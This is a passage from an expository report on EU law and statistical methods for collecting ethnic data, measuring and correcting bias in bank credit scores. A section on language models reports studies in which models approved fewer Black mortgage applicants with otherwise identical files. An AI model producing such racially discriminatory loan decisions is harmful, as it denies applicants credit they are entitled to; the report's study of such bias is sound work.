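The obvious way to obtain sensitive data is to ask people for it in a survey. Van Bekkum notes a long-running debate about whether people should state their own ethnicity or have it assigned by fixed criteria. Letting people state it themselves is more respectful, but those who expect to be treated badly may not answer. Roma have particular reasons for distrust. In 2013, for example, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, including children.

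Missing answers can reverse the survey's result. Suppose the bank refuses 200 of its 500 Roma applicants (40%) and 20% of everyone else. If 30% of the accepted Roma applicants answer but only 5% of the refused ones do, the survey has answers from 90 accepted and 10 refused Roma applicants, an apparent refusal rate of 10%. If the other applicants are equally likely to answer whether accepted or refused, their apparent refusal rate is still 20%, and the score would seem to favour Roma applicants. The bank could avoid this by asking before it decides, but applicants might then fear that their answer will affect the decision.

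Organisations can also infer sensitive data without people's cooperation. In the United States, regulators have estimated borrowers' ethnicity from surnames and addresses to look for discrimination in car loans. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* points out that the EU's ban on using sensitive data, in Article 9 of the GDPR, covers data that reveal ethnic origin, so an organisation may not derive ethnicity from other personal data either. A bank therefore needs Article 4a of the AI Act whether it asks customers for their ethnicity or infers it.

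Guessing applicants' ethnic origin also distorts the measured bias. Suppose a method based on surnames and postcodes is as accurate as the learned pattern described earlier, and labels 450 Roma applicants and 475 others as Roma. If the bank refuses 40% of Roma applicants and 20% of others, and the method's errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the refusal rate will be about 30% in the labelled group and about 20% among the rest, so the measured gap is half the true one. If the score penalises certain postcodes, the errors are related to the decisions, and the measured gap may be too large. The bank can correct for this only if it knows how often the method is wrong, and for that it needs a sample of people whose origin it knows.

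### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* gives the example of replacing Anna, a 35-year-old electrician, with a fictional Betty, a 36-year-old plumber. Analysts can use such records to study patterns without handling anyone's real record.

The bank must consider synthetic data under condition (a), but synthetic data seldom solves the problem by itself. The program that generates the records needs real data on Roma applicants to imitate how they differ from others. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider may need the exception just to create the synthetic data. If the bank instead assigns ethnic origin to its records at random, in the right overall proportion, the file will show no link between origin and refusals, however biased the score is.

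Synthetic records are more useful once someone has lawfully collected a real sample. The bank could then delete the sample and keep the synthetic version for later tests or share it with an outside auditor, provided that nobody can trace a record back to a real person. EDF warns that synthetic data can reproduce the gaps and biases of the original. Rare groups are at particular risk because the program that generates the data has few examples of them to work from. According to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy*, methods that protect privacy in bias analysis are understudied. A bank that relies on one should therefore check it against real data at least once.

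### The Dutch student-grant audit

The most practical alternative may be an organisation that already has the data. A Dutch case shows how this can work. The education agency DUO pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud, sometimes with a home visit. The profile used type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. It did not include ethnic origin, and DUO had no record of it.

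In 2023 journalists reported that students whom DUO had accused of fraud very often had a migration background. DUO then worked with Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to examine the profile. At first the auditors lacked sensitive data and, as van Bekkum reports, tested for bias against groups that equality law does not protect. One of their tools sorted students into clusters with similar features and identified clusters that the system treated differently. This method can identify groups to investigate further, but it can't establish that a cluster consists mainly of one ethnic group.

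Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could fill that gap because it has population data on where people and their parents were born. It supplied totals by migration background, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any individual student's origin. The audit covered more than 250,000 students. Those with a non-European migration background had received higher risk scores than students of Dutch origin, and DUO had selected them for checks more often. The distance factor helps explain this, because these students more often lived close to their parents. The government apologised in 2024 and later set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

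A bank could copy the design. It would send the office a list of applicants and decisions, which contains no special categories of data, and the office would match the list with its own records and return refusal rates by group. The bank would never hold anyone's ethnic origin. Published figures for each postcode are no substitute, because they describe all residents and not the people who apply for loans. (Van Bekkum makes the same point about students.)

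But DUO is a public body, and the national statistics office may have no legal power to do such work for a private lender. The categories in official statistics also limit which biases the method can find. Dutch statistics on origin are based on countries of birth, so a Roma applicant whose family has lived in the Netherlands for generations counts as Dutch. The method would therefore find a bias against people with Moroccan or Turkish parents in the Netherlands, but probably miss one against Roma. French official statistics generally don't record ethnic origin at all.

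Where the method does work, a bank may not be allowed to use the others. Condition (a) allows the use of sensitive data only if other data, including anonymised data, would not be effective. A bank that could get adequate totals from a statistics office may therefore have no right to run its own survey.

### The argument over wider access

The preamble to the Omnibus cites a joint opinion of 20 January 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies did not oppose the wider permission in principle, but wanted the law to limit it to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and to keep the standard of strict necessity. The European Parliament and Council kept that standard and listed the relevant harms in paragraph 2. The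 list excludes little in lending, where almost any ethnic bias worth testing for could lead to unlawful discrimination.

Civil society groups objected more strongly. EDRi argues that Article 4a makes sensitive data a normal part of AI development instead of an exception. It also argues that authorities will find misuse harder to detect in systems that are not high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to them. EDF objects that organisations will often decide for themselves whether they need the data, how much they may use and whether they have kept within the limits. It adds that testers can use the data without people's consent, and cites a warning from the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions that large-scale collection of sensitive data could become normal.

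EDF is right that much depends on self-assessment, since Article 4a does not require a bank to notify anyone or get approval before a test. A duty to notify the data protection authority would have met part of this objection with little extra work. EDRi's point about oversight is strongest for products such as marketing tools. Their makers could collect health or ethnic data in the name of fairness, and would have few other records under the AI Act for an inspector to examine.

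In credit scoring, the greater danger seems to be that banks will collect too little ethnic data rather than too much. Few are likely to be eager to collect it, because testing for bias costs money and may produce evidence against them, and Article 4a does not require deployers to test.

The argument for wider access is that the old rule left some organisations responsible for discrimination they could not lawfully measure. Van Bekkum describes the Dutch dating app Breeze, whose algorithm risked disadvantaging users of certain ethnic origins. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to change it. But a dating app is not high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze use ethnic data to test whether a change worked. A bank with a biased fraud filter would have been in the same position. Article 4a now covers both, and for lenders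 this benefit seems to outweigh the risks, provided that authorities check the deletion and access logs.

### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission's other proposal of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy law, would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR itself for sensitive data that remain in AI developers' data sets or models despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would have to remove such data when they found them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from affecting the system's output or reaching others. EDRi raises the same objection to this exception as to Article 4a.

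The amendment would do little to help a bank that wants to test for ethnic bias, because the bank would be collecting the data deliberately. It might help a bank that trains a model on raw bank statements and can't find every donation to a mosque, but the Consumer Credit Directive would still forbid using such information to assess an applicant. The amendment was still a proposal in June 2026 and will take effect only if the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

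## Measuring bias in a credit score

A bank that lawfully holds data on its applicants' ethnic origin or sex still has to choose how to measure bias. Two analysts can disagree about whether a score is biased, even with the same applicants and decisions, because they use different measures. The AI Act does not settle which of them is right.

### What Article 10 requires

Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This covers the training data, the validation data (records for choosing between versions of a model) and the testing data (records kept back for a final check). Article 10(2)(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The 2026 amendments left both points unchanged.

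Article 10(3) requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a credit score, those people are applicants, but a lender knows the repayment history only of the applicants it accepted. Its data therefore don't fully represent applicants, and whether they comply depends partly on how representative "sufficiently representative" data must be.

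Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the setting in which the system will operate. A scoring company that fits its model to Spanish borrowers can't simply sell it to a Finnish bank. Under Article 42(1), a model trained and tested on data that reflect the Finnish setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4).

The Act does not define bias. Meding notes that researchers don't agree on a definition either, with one classification listing two categories of bias and another listing 21. He therefore uses a 2021 Commission definition of bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, but this leaves a lender to work out what "unfair" means.

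Meding also reads Article 10(2)(f) as a duty to examine a model's input data, whereas most fairness metrics describe its decisions. A provider could satisfy that strict reading by checking only that its records include enough Roma borrowers, but this would be unwise, because it is hard to judge whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to discrimination without looking at the model's decisions. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", though it leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

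Article 15(4) does deal with outputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after launch. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Lending creates such a feedback loop because a refused applicant leaves no repayment record, so the data used to train the next model can't show that the refusal was a mistake. Most credit scores don't update themselves, however. Staff refit them every year or two, which Article 15(4) probably does not cover. The loop then falls under Article 10(2)(f), which mentions data outputs that influence future inputs.

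### Three measures on the same applicants

Suppose group A has 8,000 applicants, of whom 90% would repay, and group B has 2,000, of whom 80% would. In both groups the model approves 90% of the good risks (people who would repay) and 30% of the bad risks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Good risks | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| Good risks approved | 6,480 | 1,440 |
| Bad risks approved | 240 | 120 |
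| Approval rate | 84% | 78% |
| Good risks refused | 10% | 10% |
| Bad risks approved, as a share of bad risks | 30% | 30% |
| Repayment among the approved | 96.4% | 92.3% |

Let $D=1$ mean that the bank approves an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ the applicant's group. The approval-rate gap compares decisions and ignores repayment:

$$P(D=1\mid G=A)-P(D=1\mid G=B)$$

Here it is 6 percentage points. The error-rate gap compares people who are alike in whether they would repay. There are two versions of it, one for good risks refused and one for bad risks approved:

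$$P(D=0\mid Y=1,G=A)-P(D=0\mid Y=1,G=B)$$

$$P(D=1\mid Y=0,G=A)-P(D=1\mid Y=0,G=B)$$

Both are zero in the example. Calibration starts from the score instead. If $S$ is the estimated probability of repayment, a score is calibrated in both groups when, for every value $s$,

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=B)=s$$

Among people with an estimated 90% chance of repaying, for example, 90% of each group should repay. If the bank sees only "approve" or "refuse", the nearest equivalent is the repayment rate among approved applicants, which differs between the groups by about 4 points here. Even a fully calibrated score can produce different repayment rates among approved applicants if one group has more people just above the cut-off.

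The model treats the groups equally by one measure and unequally by two. Group B's applicants get fewer loans, yet B borrowers default about twice as often as A borrowers. An analyst who looked only at approvals would suspect bias against B, but might conclude from repayment alone that the bank had been too generous to B.

### Why the measures conflict

This conflict is not a flaw of the particular model. Let $p$ be the share of good risks in a group, $t$ the share of good risks that the model approves and $f$ the share of bad risks that it approves. Among approved applicants, the ratio of people who repay to people who default is

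$$\frac{t}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In both groups, $t/f$ is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The second factor is 9 in group A and 4 in group B, so the ratios are 27 to 1 and 12 to 1, giving the repayment rates of 96.4% and 92.3% in the table. When $p$ differs between the groups, equal error rates produce unequal repayment rates unless the model never approves a bad risk.

A group's approval rate is $f+(t-f)p$, where $p$ is the share of good risks in the group, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of good and bad risks that the model approves. If two groups have the same $t$ and $f$ but different values of $p$, their approval rates can be equal only if $t=f$. The model is then useless, because it approves the same share of bad risks as good ones.

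The bank could instead require equal repayment rates among approved applicants. It might apply a stricter cut-off to group B, so that the model approves only 10% of B's bad risks and 67.5% of its good ones. Of the 1,120 B applicants approved, 96.4% would then repay, the same share as in group A. But the approval rate in group B would fall to 56%, and the bank would turn away almost a third of the B applicants who would have repaid.

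Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017), whom Meding cites, proved general versions of this result. Except in special cases such as perfect prediction, a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates in two groups that repay at different rates. More data or a more powerful model doesn't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction almost perfect.

Because the measures are incompatible, a developer can abuse them by calculating several and publishing the one that looks best. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". A lender can guard against it by reporting all three measures and writing down, before anyone sees the results, which gap would lead it to act. The approval rate seems the natural choice for a first look at indirect discrimination, because the first legal question is whether a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. Error rates and calibration are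 more useful for the next question, whether the lender can justify the difference.

None of the three measures explains why group B repays less often. If lenders charged B borrowers higher interest for years, some of those borrowers defaulted because of it. A score that predicts those defaults accurately will still pass a calibration test.

### No legal threshold

Many fairness tools flag a problem when one group's approval rate is less than 80% of another's. This "four-fifths rule" comes from hiring guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is not part of EU law, and even in the United States regulators use it only as a rule of thumb.

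In the example, approval rates of 78% for group B and 84% for group A give a ratio of 0.93, so the score would pass comfortably. The gap looks larger if the analyst compares refusals instead. The bank refuses 22% of group B and 16% of group A, so B's applicants are almost 40% more likely to be refused. In the earlier postcode example, approval rates of 60% in the mostly Roma district and 81% elsewhere give a ratio of 0.74, which fails.

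The Court of Justice has never set a percentage above which a gap between groups suggests discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British rule protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court thought this gap did not look considerable on its face, but added that a smaller one could be enough if it persisted over a long period. A 6-point gap in a lender's approval rates is therefore less reassuring if it recurs every year than if it appears once.

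### Groups too small to judge

Suppose the bank knows the group of only 200 applicants from B, and approved 78% of them. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{200}}\approx 0.057$$

or about 5.7 points either way. B's true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to just under 84%, so the sample barely separates it from A's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 84% and 78%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank needs about 670 people from each group:

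$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.84\times0.16+0.78\times0.22}{0.06^2}$$

The survey of 500 Roma and 500 other applicants in the previous section was large enough to detect a gap of 10 points. It would miss a gap of 6 points about one time in three. Adding more applicants from the majority, whom the bank can find easily, would help somewhat, but condition (a) and the strict necessity test in Article 4a weigh against surveying more people.

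Error rates need even larger samples because each is calculated from only part of a group. Of the 200 known B applicants, about 40 would be bad risks. Even if the bank could identify them all, the margin of error on their 30% approval rate would be about 14 percentage points.

"No statistically significant difference" is a weak defence when it comes from a small test, because a lender could get that result for almost any score by testing few enough people. The report should include the margin of error next to the measured gap between groups, so that readers can see how large a bias the test could have missed.

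### The repayments nobody observes

The table above includes numbers that no bank can have, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank sees only the 6,480 repayments and 240 defaults in group A, and the 1,440 repayments and 120 defaults in group B. It has no outcomes for the 1,280 people it refused from A and the 440 it refused from B.

The bank can calculate the approval-rate gap without repayment data. It can also calculate repayment among approved applicants once they have had time to default. But it can check calibration only for scores above the cut-off, and most of the harm from a score that is too pessimistic about a group occurs below it.

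Error rates are affected most, because the bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If none of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the model approved 100% of the good risks in that group. If all of them would have, it approved 1,440 of 1,880, or about 77%. For group A, the range is 84% to 100%. The bank's records are therefore consistent with bias against B, bias against A or no bias.

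Lenders have three ways to narrow these ranges. The most common is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar files. This works badly when the old decisions depended on something outside the file. If branch managers accepted Roma applicants only when they made an unusually good impression, the Roma borrowers on record are better risks than their files suggest, so the estimated repayment rate for refused Roma applicants will be too high.

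A credit bureau can sometimes show how refused applicants handled a loan from another lender. But those who got such a loan are probably less risky than the other refused applicants.

The most convincing evidence comes from lending to a random sample of people below the cut-off. If the bank accepted one in ten of the applicants it now refuses, it would make 128 extra loans in group A, of which 56% would be repaid, and 44 in group B, of which 36% would be repaid. At a loss of €3,000 per default, the 84 defaults would cost about €250,000. With only 44 loans in group B, the margin of error for that group's repayment rate would still be around 14 percentage points.

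Article 18(6) of the Consumer Credit Directive is also an obstacle, because it lets a lender grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. An experiment limited to applicants just below the cut-off who are still likely to repay is easier to defend than one that covers everybody, but it would reveal less about the applicants with the lowest scores.

Recorded repayment outcomes may themselves reflect unequal treatment. If staff offer payment holidays more readily to some customers than to others, one borrower may be recorded as defaulting and another, with the same difficulties, as repaying. That difference affects every measure that uses repayment outcomes.

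### Groups within groups

So far the comparison has been between two groups. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* criticises fairness research for often stopping there, when several characteristics may be involved in discrimination at once. A score can pass every test on a single characteristic and still fail people who combine two, as in this invented case:

| Approved | Women | Men | Both sexes |
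|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3,300 of 4,000 (82.5%) | 3,100 of 4,000 (77.5%) | 80% |
| Minority | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 80% |
| Both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The bank's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for minority women than for minority men, even though tests by sex alone and by origin alone show no gap. Meding notes that it is unsettled whether EU law recognises such a combination as discrimination in its own right, and the *Parris* judgment illustrates this. A lender still has reasons to check for such a gap, since a difference between minority women and minority men is also a difference by sex.

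It is seldom possible to check every combination of characteristics for bias. Six characteristics with two values each produce 64 groups, so 10,000 applicants would average about 156 per group, with far fewer in the rare ones. Testing all 64 groups at the usual 5% level would also produce about three false alarms even if the score had no bias. It is more sensible to choose a few combinations in advance for a stated reason, such as complaints from Roma women or a known gap in the training data.

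### Paired tests on an opaque model

The measures above compare groups of real applicants, who differ in many ways. A paired test scores the same application twice, changing only one detail. It works like the postcode check described earlier, but is repeated for hundreds of applications. Any systematic difference in the scores must come from the changed detail. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works or have any repayment data.

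The choice of applications affects the test result. Suppose the small formula from the beginning also added 0.4 to $z$ for certain postcodes, as in the refitting example. With the cut-off at 10%, the applicant with five years in the job would again lose the loan, but the score of one with ten years would rise from about 5% to 7%, and that applicant would keep it. A tester who used only strong applications would find no changed decisions, so the test should include many cases near the cut-off and also report changes in the score. The choice of applications matters more for a model of several hundred decision trees, in which a postcode may count against renters but not homeowners.

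A paired test is well suited to finding direct discrimination because it resembles the legal question of how the bank would have treated the same person with a different origin. It is much weaker at detecting discrimination through proxies. If the model has no field for ethnic origin, the tester cannot change it directly. Changing the applicant's name will have no effect on a model that does not use names, even if several other inputs together act as a proxy for Roma origin.

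The tester can change all those inputs at once, but then has to decide which are tied to being Roma and which are ordinary financial facts. Some of the altered copies will also be unrealistic, such as a man with a record of maternity pay. A paired test that finds no bias therefore doesn't replace a comparison of approval rates.

### Language models that judge loan applications

Paired tests are particularly useful for large language models, which process applications as text, so a name or phrase that nobody chose as an input can affect their output. Punzi and colleagues describe how a firm that builds a recruitment system on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. A lender that lacks this information about its model can still run paired tests.

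Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang measured racial bias in language models' decisions on American mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took 1,000 real applications and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. At the lowest credit score, 640, the main model recommended approval for about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants with otherwise identical applications. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant for the same chance of approval. When the researchers added an instruction to decide without bias, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

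That design gives clear evidence of unequal treatment by race, because only race differed. It does not show how the models would behave if applications left out race, as applications to EU lenders should.

In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues gave language models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, converted from tables into text in several formats. The format changed both the accuracy of the decisions and the gaps between groups, and some formats that improved accuracy widened the gaps. Including solved examples in the prompt raised performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, but its effect on fairness varied between data sets.

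Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their figures don't show how large any bias in current models is. The finding that wording and layout affect the results is of more lasting use to testers. A lender should test the exact model, prompt and format it uses, and test again whenever its supplier updates the model. It should also submit each version several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and a tester can't tell that variation from discrimination with a single pair.

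### The unfinished European standards

The Act leaves the choice of methods largely to technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the two that matter most here, prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18284 on the quality of data sets ("pr" marks a draft). The German standards institute's project page for the bias standard, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a November 2026 edition of the draft. Its page for the data standard, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, shows no published draft. The data standard is meant to define metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is, which would make Article 10(3) more specific.

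The bias draft is wider in scope than Article 10 on Meding's reading, since it includes bias from the algorithm's design as well as from data. It is also narrower, because it covers only bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". If a lender leaves differences between groups out of its specification, there might be little unwanted bias to find. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should limit that reading, but an inspector would do well to ask for the specification first.

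Following either draft does not currently give a provider a presumption of conformity, because a standard has that effect only after the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the first such citation under the AI Act on 19 October 2026, for EN 18286 on quality management. That standard covers how a provider organises its work, which does not guarantee that the provider's credit scores are unbiased.

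Even if the Commission also cites the bias standard, an authority will still be able to rebut the presumption of conformity, and the presumption will not cover the Race Equality Directive or the Consumer Credit Directive. Meding warns that fairness standards can create a false sense of safety, and a certificate that a court is free to disregard is a good example.

Under a temporary fast track that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted for AI standards, a draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the comments go into the next version. If prEN 18283 takes this route, lenders could start to rely on it before objections to its definition of bias are answered. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

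For now, lenders can use less formal guidance. *Standardised bias?* mentions a document on treating unwanted bias, based on the international specification ISO/IEC TS 12791, but stresses that both are technical specifications, not standards. The *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025), on the website of Estonia's equality commissioner, comes with a spreadsheet for working through the analysis step by step.

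Waiting for the final standard would be risky because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are a year away. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, is urging banks to test their credit scores for bias now, because retraining a model and revising its data take months.

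## Correcting a biased credit score

When a test finds a gap between groups that the lender can't justify, someone has to change the data, the model or the decisions. Article 10(2)(g) of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate such biases but does not name a method. Meding reads the article as being about inputs, and adds that researchers have done little work on correcting bias in input data. Chhun, Fliche and Uri, who work for the French financial supervisor, disagree with that reading. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (2026), they argue that the duty must concern a system's outputs, because it refers to the harm that using the system may cause.

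A lender can intervene at six points, which differ mainly in the group data they require.

| Step | What changes | Group data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the protected characteristic | The list of inputs | None, except to check the result |
| Drop proxies | The list of inputs | A sample of people, to find the proxies |
| Reweight the training data | How much each past loan counts | The group of each past borrower |
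| Constrain the training | The goal of the fitting procedure | The group of each past borrower |
| Adjust decisions near the cut-off | Borderline decisions | The group of each borderline applicant |
| Set separate cut-offs | Every decision between the two cut-offs | The group of every applicant |

### Leaving out the protected characteristic

EU law effectively requires lenders to leave ethnic origin and sex out of a credit score, because adding or deducting points for either is direct discrimination. But the model often learns proxies for them from other data, which undoes the removal, and Chhun and colleagues call removal largely obsolete as a safeguard.

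Leaving gender out of a credit model can even increase discrimination. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two colleagues used a large public data set from a global online lender to simulate three legal regimes. The lender could collect applicants' gender and use it in the model, collect it but not use it as an input, or neither collect nor use it. Banning the use of gender led to significantly more discrimination and slightly less profit, according to *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022), a summary from Ovchinnikov's own Smith School of Business.

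In the earlier example of women and men with identical files, the score that left out sex put everyone's risk at 7%. A bank that refuses everyone above 6.5% would turn away all these women, although their actual risk of 6% is below its limit.

The finding does not hold for every group. Adding a characteristic to a model helps people whose risk it had overstated and hurts people whose risk it had understated. If Roma borrowers in the bank's records defaulted more often than their files would suggest, for whatever reason, using applicants' origin in the model would lead to more refusals of Roma. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a major American online lending platform, also starts from the concern that models without race and gender can inadvertently favour certain groups.

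A European bank could not adopt the first regime anyway. For data on sex, its position is closest to the second, in which it may hold the data but not use them as an input. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) finds a little room for exceptions. A model might use an input only for the group in which that input is predictive, which need not harm the other group. But the women in the example would need a term that shifts the score of their whole group, and the paper considers such a term almost certainly unlawful without a causal link, even if it makes the score more accurate.

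### Leaving out proxies

The provider can also remove inputs that serve mainly as proxies for a protected characteristic. In the trial-year example, leaving out the postcode halved refusals in the mostly Roma district but led to eight more defaults. This is probably the legally safest correction, because the bank applies the same rule to everyone and needs group data only to find the proxies and test the new score.

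Removing an input works less well for a model with hundreds of them. Weerts and colleagues explain that a fitting procedure uses anything related to the outcome, so a relationship removed with one input is likely to return through less obvious ones. A model without postcodes might still infer the district from where applicants shop and how long they commute. The provider could keep removing inputs until the rest no longer predict an applicant's origin, but many of those inputs also contain real information about ability to repay.

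### Changing the training data

Before removing more inputs, the provider should check whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose staff granted payment holidays more readily to majority customers, so the records overstate minority defaults. Weerts and colleagues call this measurement bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and what the lender wants to know. The bank could correct the records without data on ethnic origin by counting anyone who missed three of the original due dates as a defaulter, with or without a payment holiday.

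If the records are beyond repair, the provider can change how much each one counts. In a common method, published by Kamiran and Calders in 2012, a record from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

A record's weight is the share of records with its group and outcome that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by their actual share. If 10% of 9,000 past borrowers from group A defaulted, and 20% of 1,000 from group B did, the overall default rate is 11%. One would then expect 110 defaulters in group B, but there are 200, so each gets a weight of 0.55, while each B borrower who repaid gets about 1.11. With all records weighted this way, both groups have a default rate of 11%, and inferring who belongs to group B improves the model's predictions much less.

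The weights are correct only if the whole difference between the groups is an error. If the difference is real, the model will understate the risk of B applicants, and the bank will lend to people who can't repay. Even if only some of the 200 defaults exist because of how staff granted payment holidays, the weights discount all 200 equally. Weerts and colleagues prefer better outcome data to methods that force equality, because those methods contain no information about whom the unequal treatment affected.

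A milder method, called oversampling, gives the smaller group more influence without changing its default rate. If the provider counts every B record nine times, B borrowers as a group get as much weight as A borrowers when the provider fits the model. But this also raises the overall default rate in the file from 11% to 15%, so the model will overestimate everyone's risk unless the provider recalibrates it.

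### Constraining the training

A fitting procedure normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. The provider can give it a different quantity to minimise:

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{gap between groups}$$

With $\lambda$ at zero, the gap has no effect on the procedure. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more accuracy the procedure gives up to narrow the gap. In a related method, adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each borrower's group from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

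Chhun and colleagues think such methods may offer the best balance between fairness and accuracy. However, the developer needs the raw data and control of the training, and many of the methods work only for certain types of model. The same paper cites research showing that models tend to learn the majority's patterns first, so ending training early can leave larger errors for minorities. In that case, longer training or a larger model may help without a fairness constraint.

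Lawyers disagree about whether a provider avoids direct discrimination by using group data only in training. A model built this way gives two applicants with the same file the same score, whatever their origin. The American legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that methods such as oversampling remove bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair, and so should not raise legal concerns. Weerts and colleagues add that discrimination requires someone to be worse off. No one is worse off if the new model is more accurate for the minority and as accurate as before for the majority.

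But the same paper also warns that when groups repay at different rates, any method that aims for equal approval rates or equal error rates has to misclassify some people deliberately, and it calls the result "hidden quotas". Suppose a constraint moves 100 loans from group A to group B. A refused applicant from group A cannot point to a separate rule for that group, but can ask why the provider chose this model. In *CHEZ*, whether the discrimination was direct depended on why the company had placed the meters high up. Here, the provider's file might state that it chose the model to change the ethnic mix of approvals. The provider has a better defence if it documented an error in the old model and used the constraint to correct it.

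### Treating the groups differently at the cut-off

The last two steps, reject-option classification and separate cut-offs, do not change the model. In reject-option classification, the bank treats scores close to the cut-off as uncertain. With a cut-off at 10%, it might approve everyone from the disadvantaged group whose estimated probability of default is between 9% and 11%, and refuse everyone else in that band. With separate cut-offs, the bank might refuse A applicants above 10% and B applicants only above 13%.

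Both methods work with any model that produces a numerical score, including one that nobody can interpret and the bank can't retrain. They can also close a gap completely. To close the gap in the example with approval rates of 84% and 78%, the bank would need to approve 120 more B applicants. If 12% of them defaulted, the bank would lose €42,000 on about 14 loans and earn interest on the other 106.

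The bank now refuses an A applicant with a 12% risk but accepts a B applicant with the same risk, only because they belong to different groups. This is a legal problem because it is very close to direct discrimination. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that the law allows only a few narrow exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination, so the bank can't defend such treatment as proportionate.

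A lender could argue that the score overestimates group B's risk. If B applicants with an estimated risk of 13% actually default only 10% of the time, a single cut-off treats people with the same real risk differently, and a separate cut-off for B corrects this. The argument is statistically sound, but after *Test-Achats* a lender can't count on a court accepting it. A court would also ask why the provider did not repair the model instead.

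Both methods require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. This creates a second obstacle for ethnic origin, because Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive bars such data from the creditworthiness assessment. For sex, the main obstacle is equality law.

### Positive action

EU law has an exception for measures that favour a disadvantaged group, known as positive action. Article 5 of the Race Equality Directive allows member states to adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but it does not itself give banks this permission. Weerts and colleagues note that only some national laws extend positive action to private organisations, so a bank would first have to find a national rule that covers it.

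The Court of Justice has mostly dealt with positive action for women at work, and it has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances and could choose him because of them. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

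Separate cut-offs look unlawful by these standards, since the bank would prefer a riskier applicant to a safer one. Weerts and colleagues think that a preference might be lawful as a tie-breaker between nearly equal scores, if a person could review each case and depart from the preference. A loan officer would then have to read every borderline file, which an online lender that decides in seconds is unlikely to want. It is also unclear what counts as a tie in lending, because a bank can usually lend to both applicants or to neither, whereas two job candidates compete for one position.

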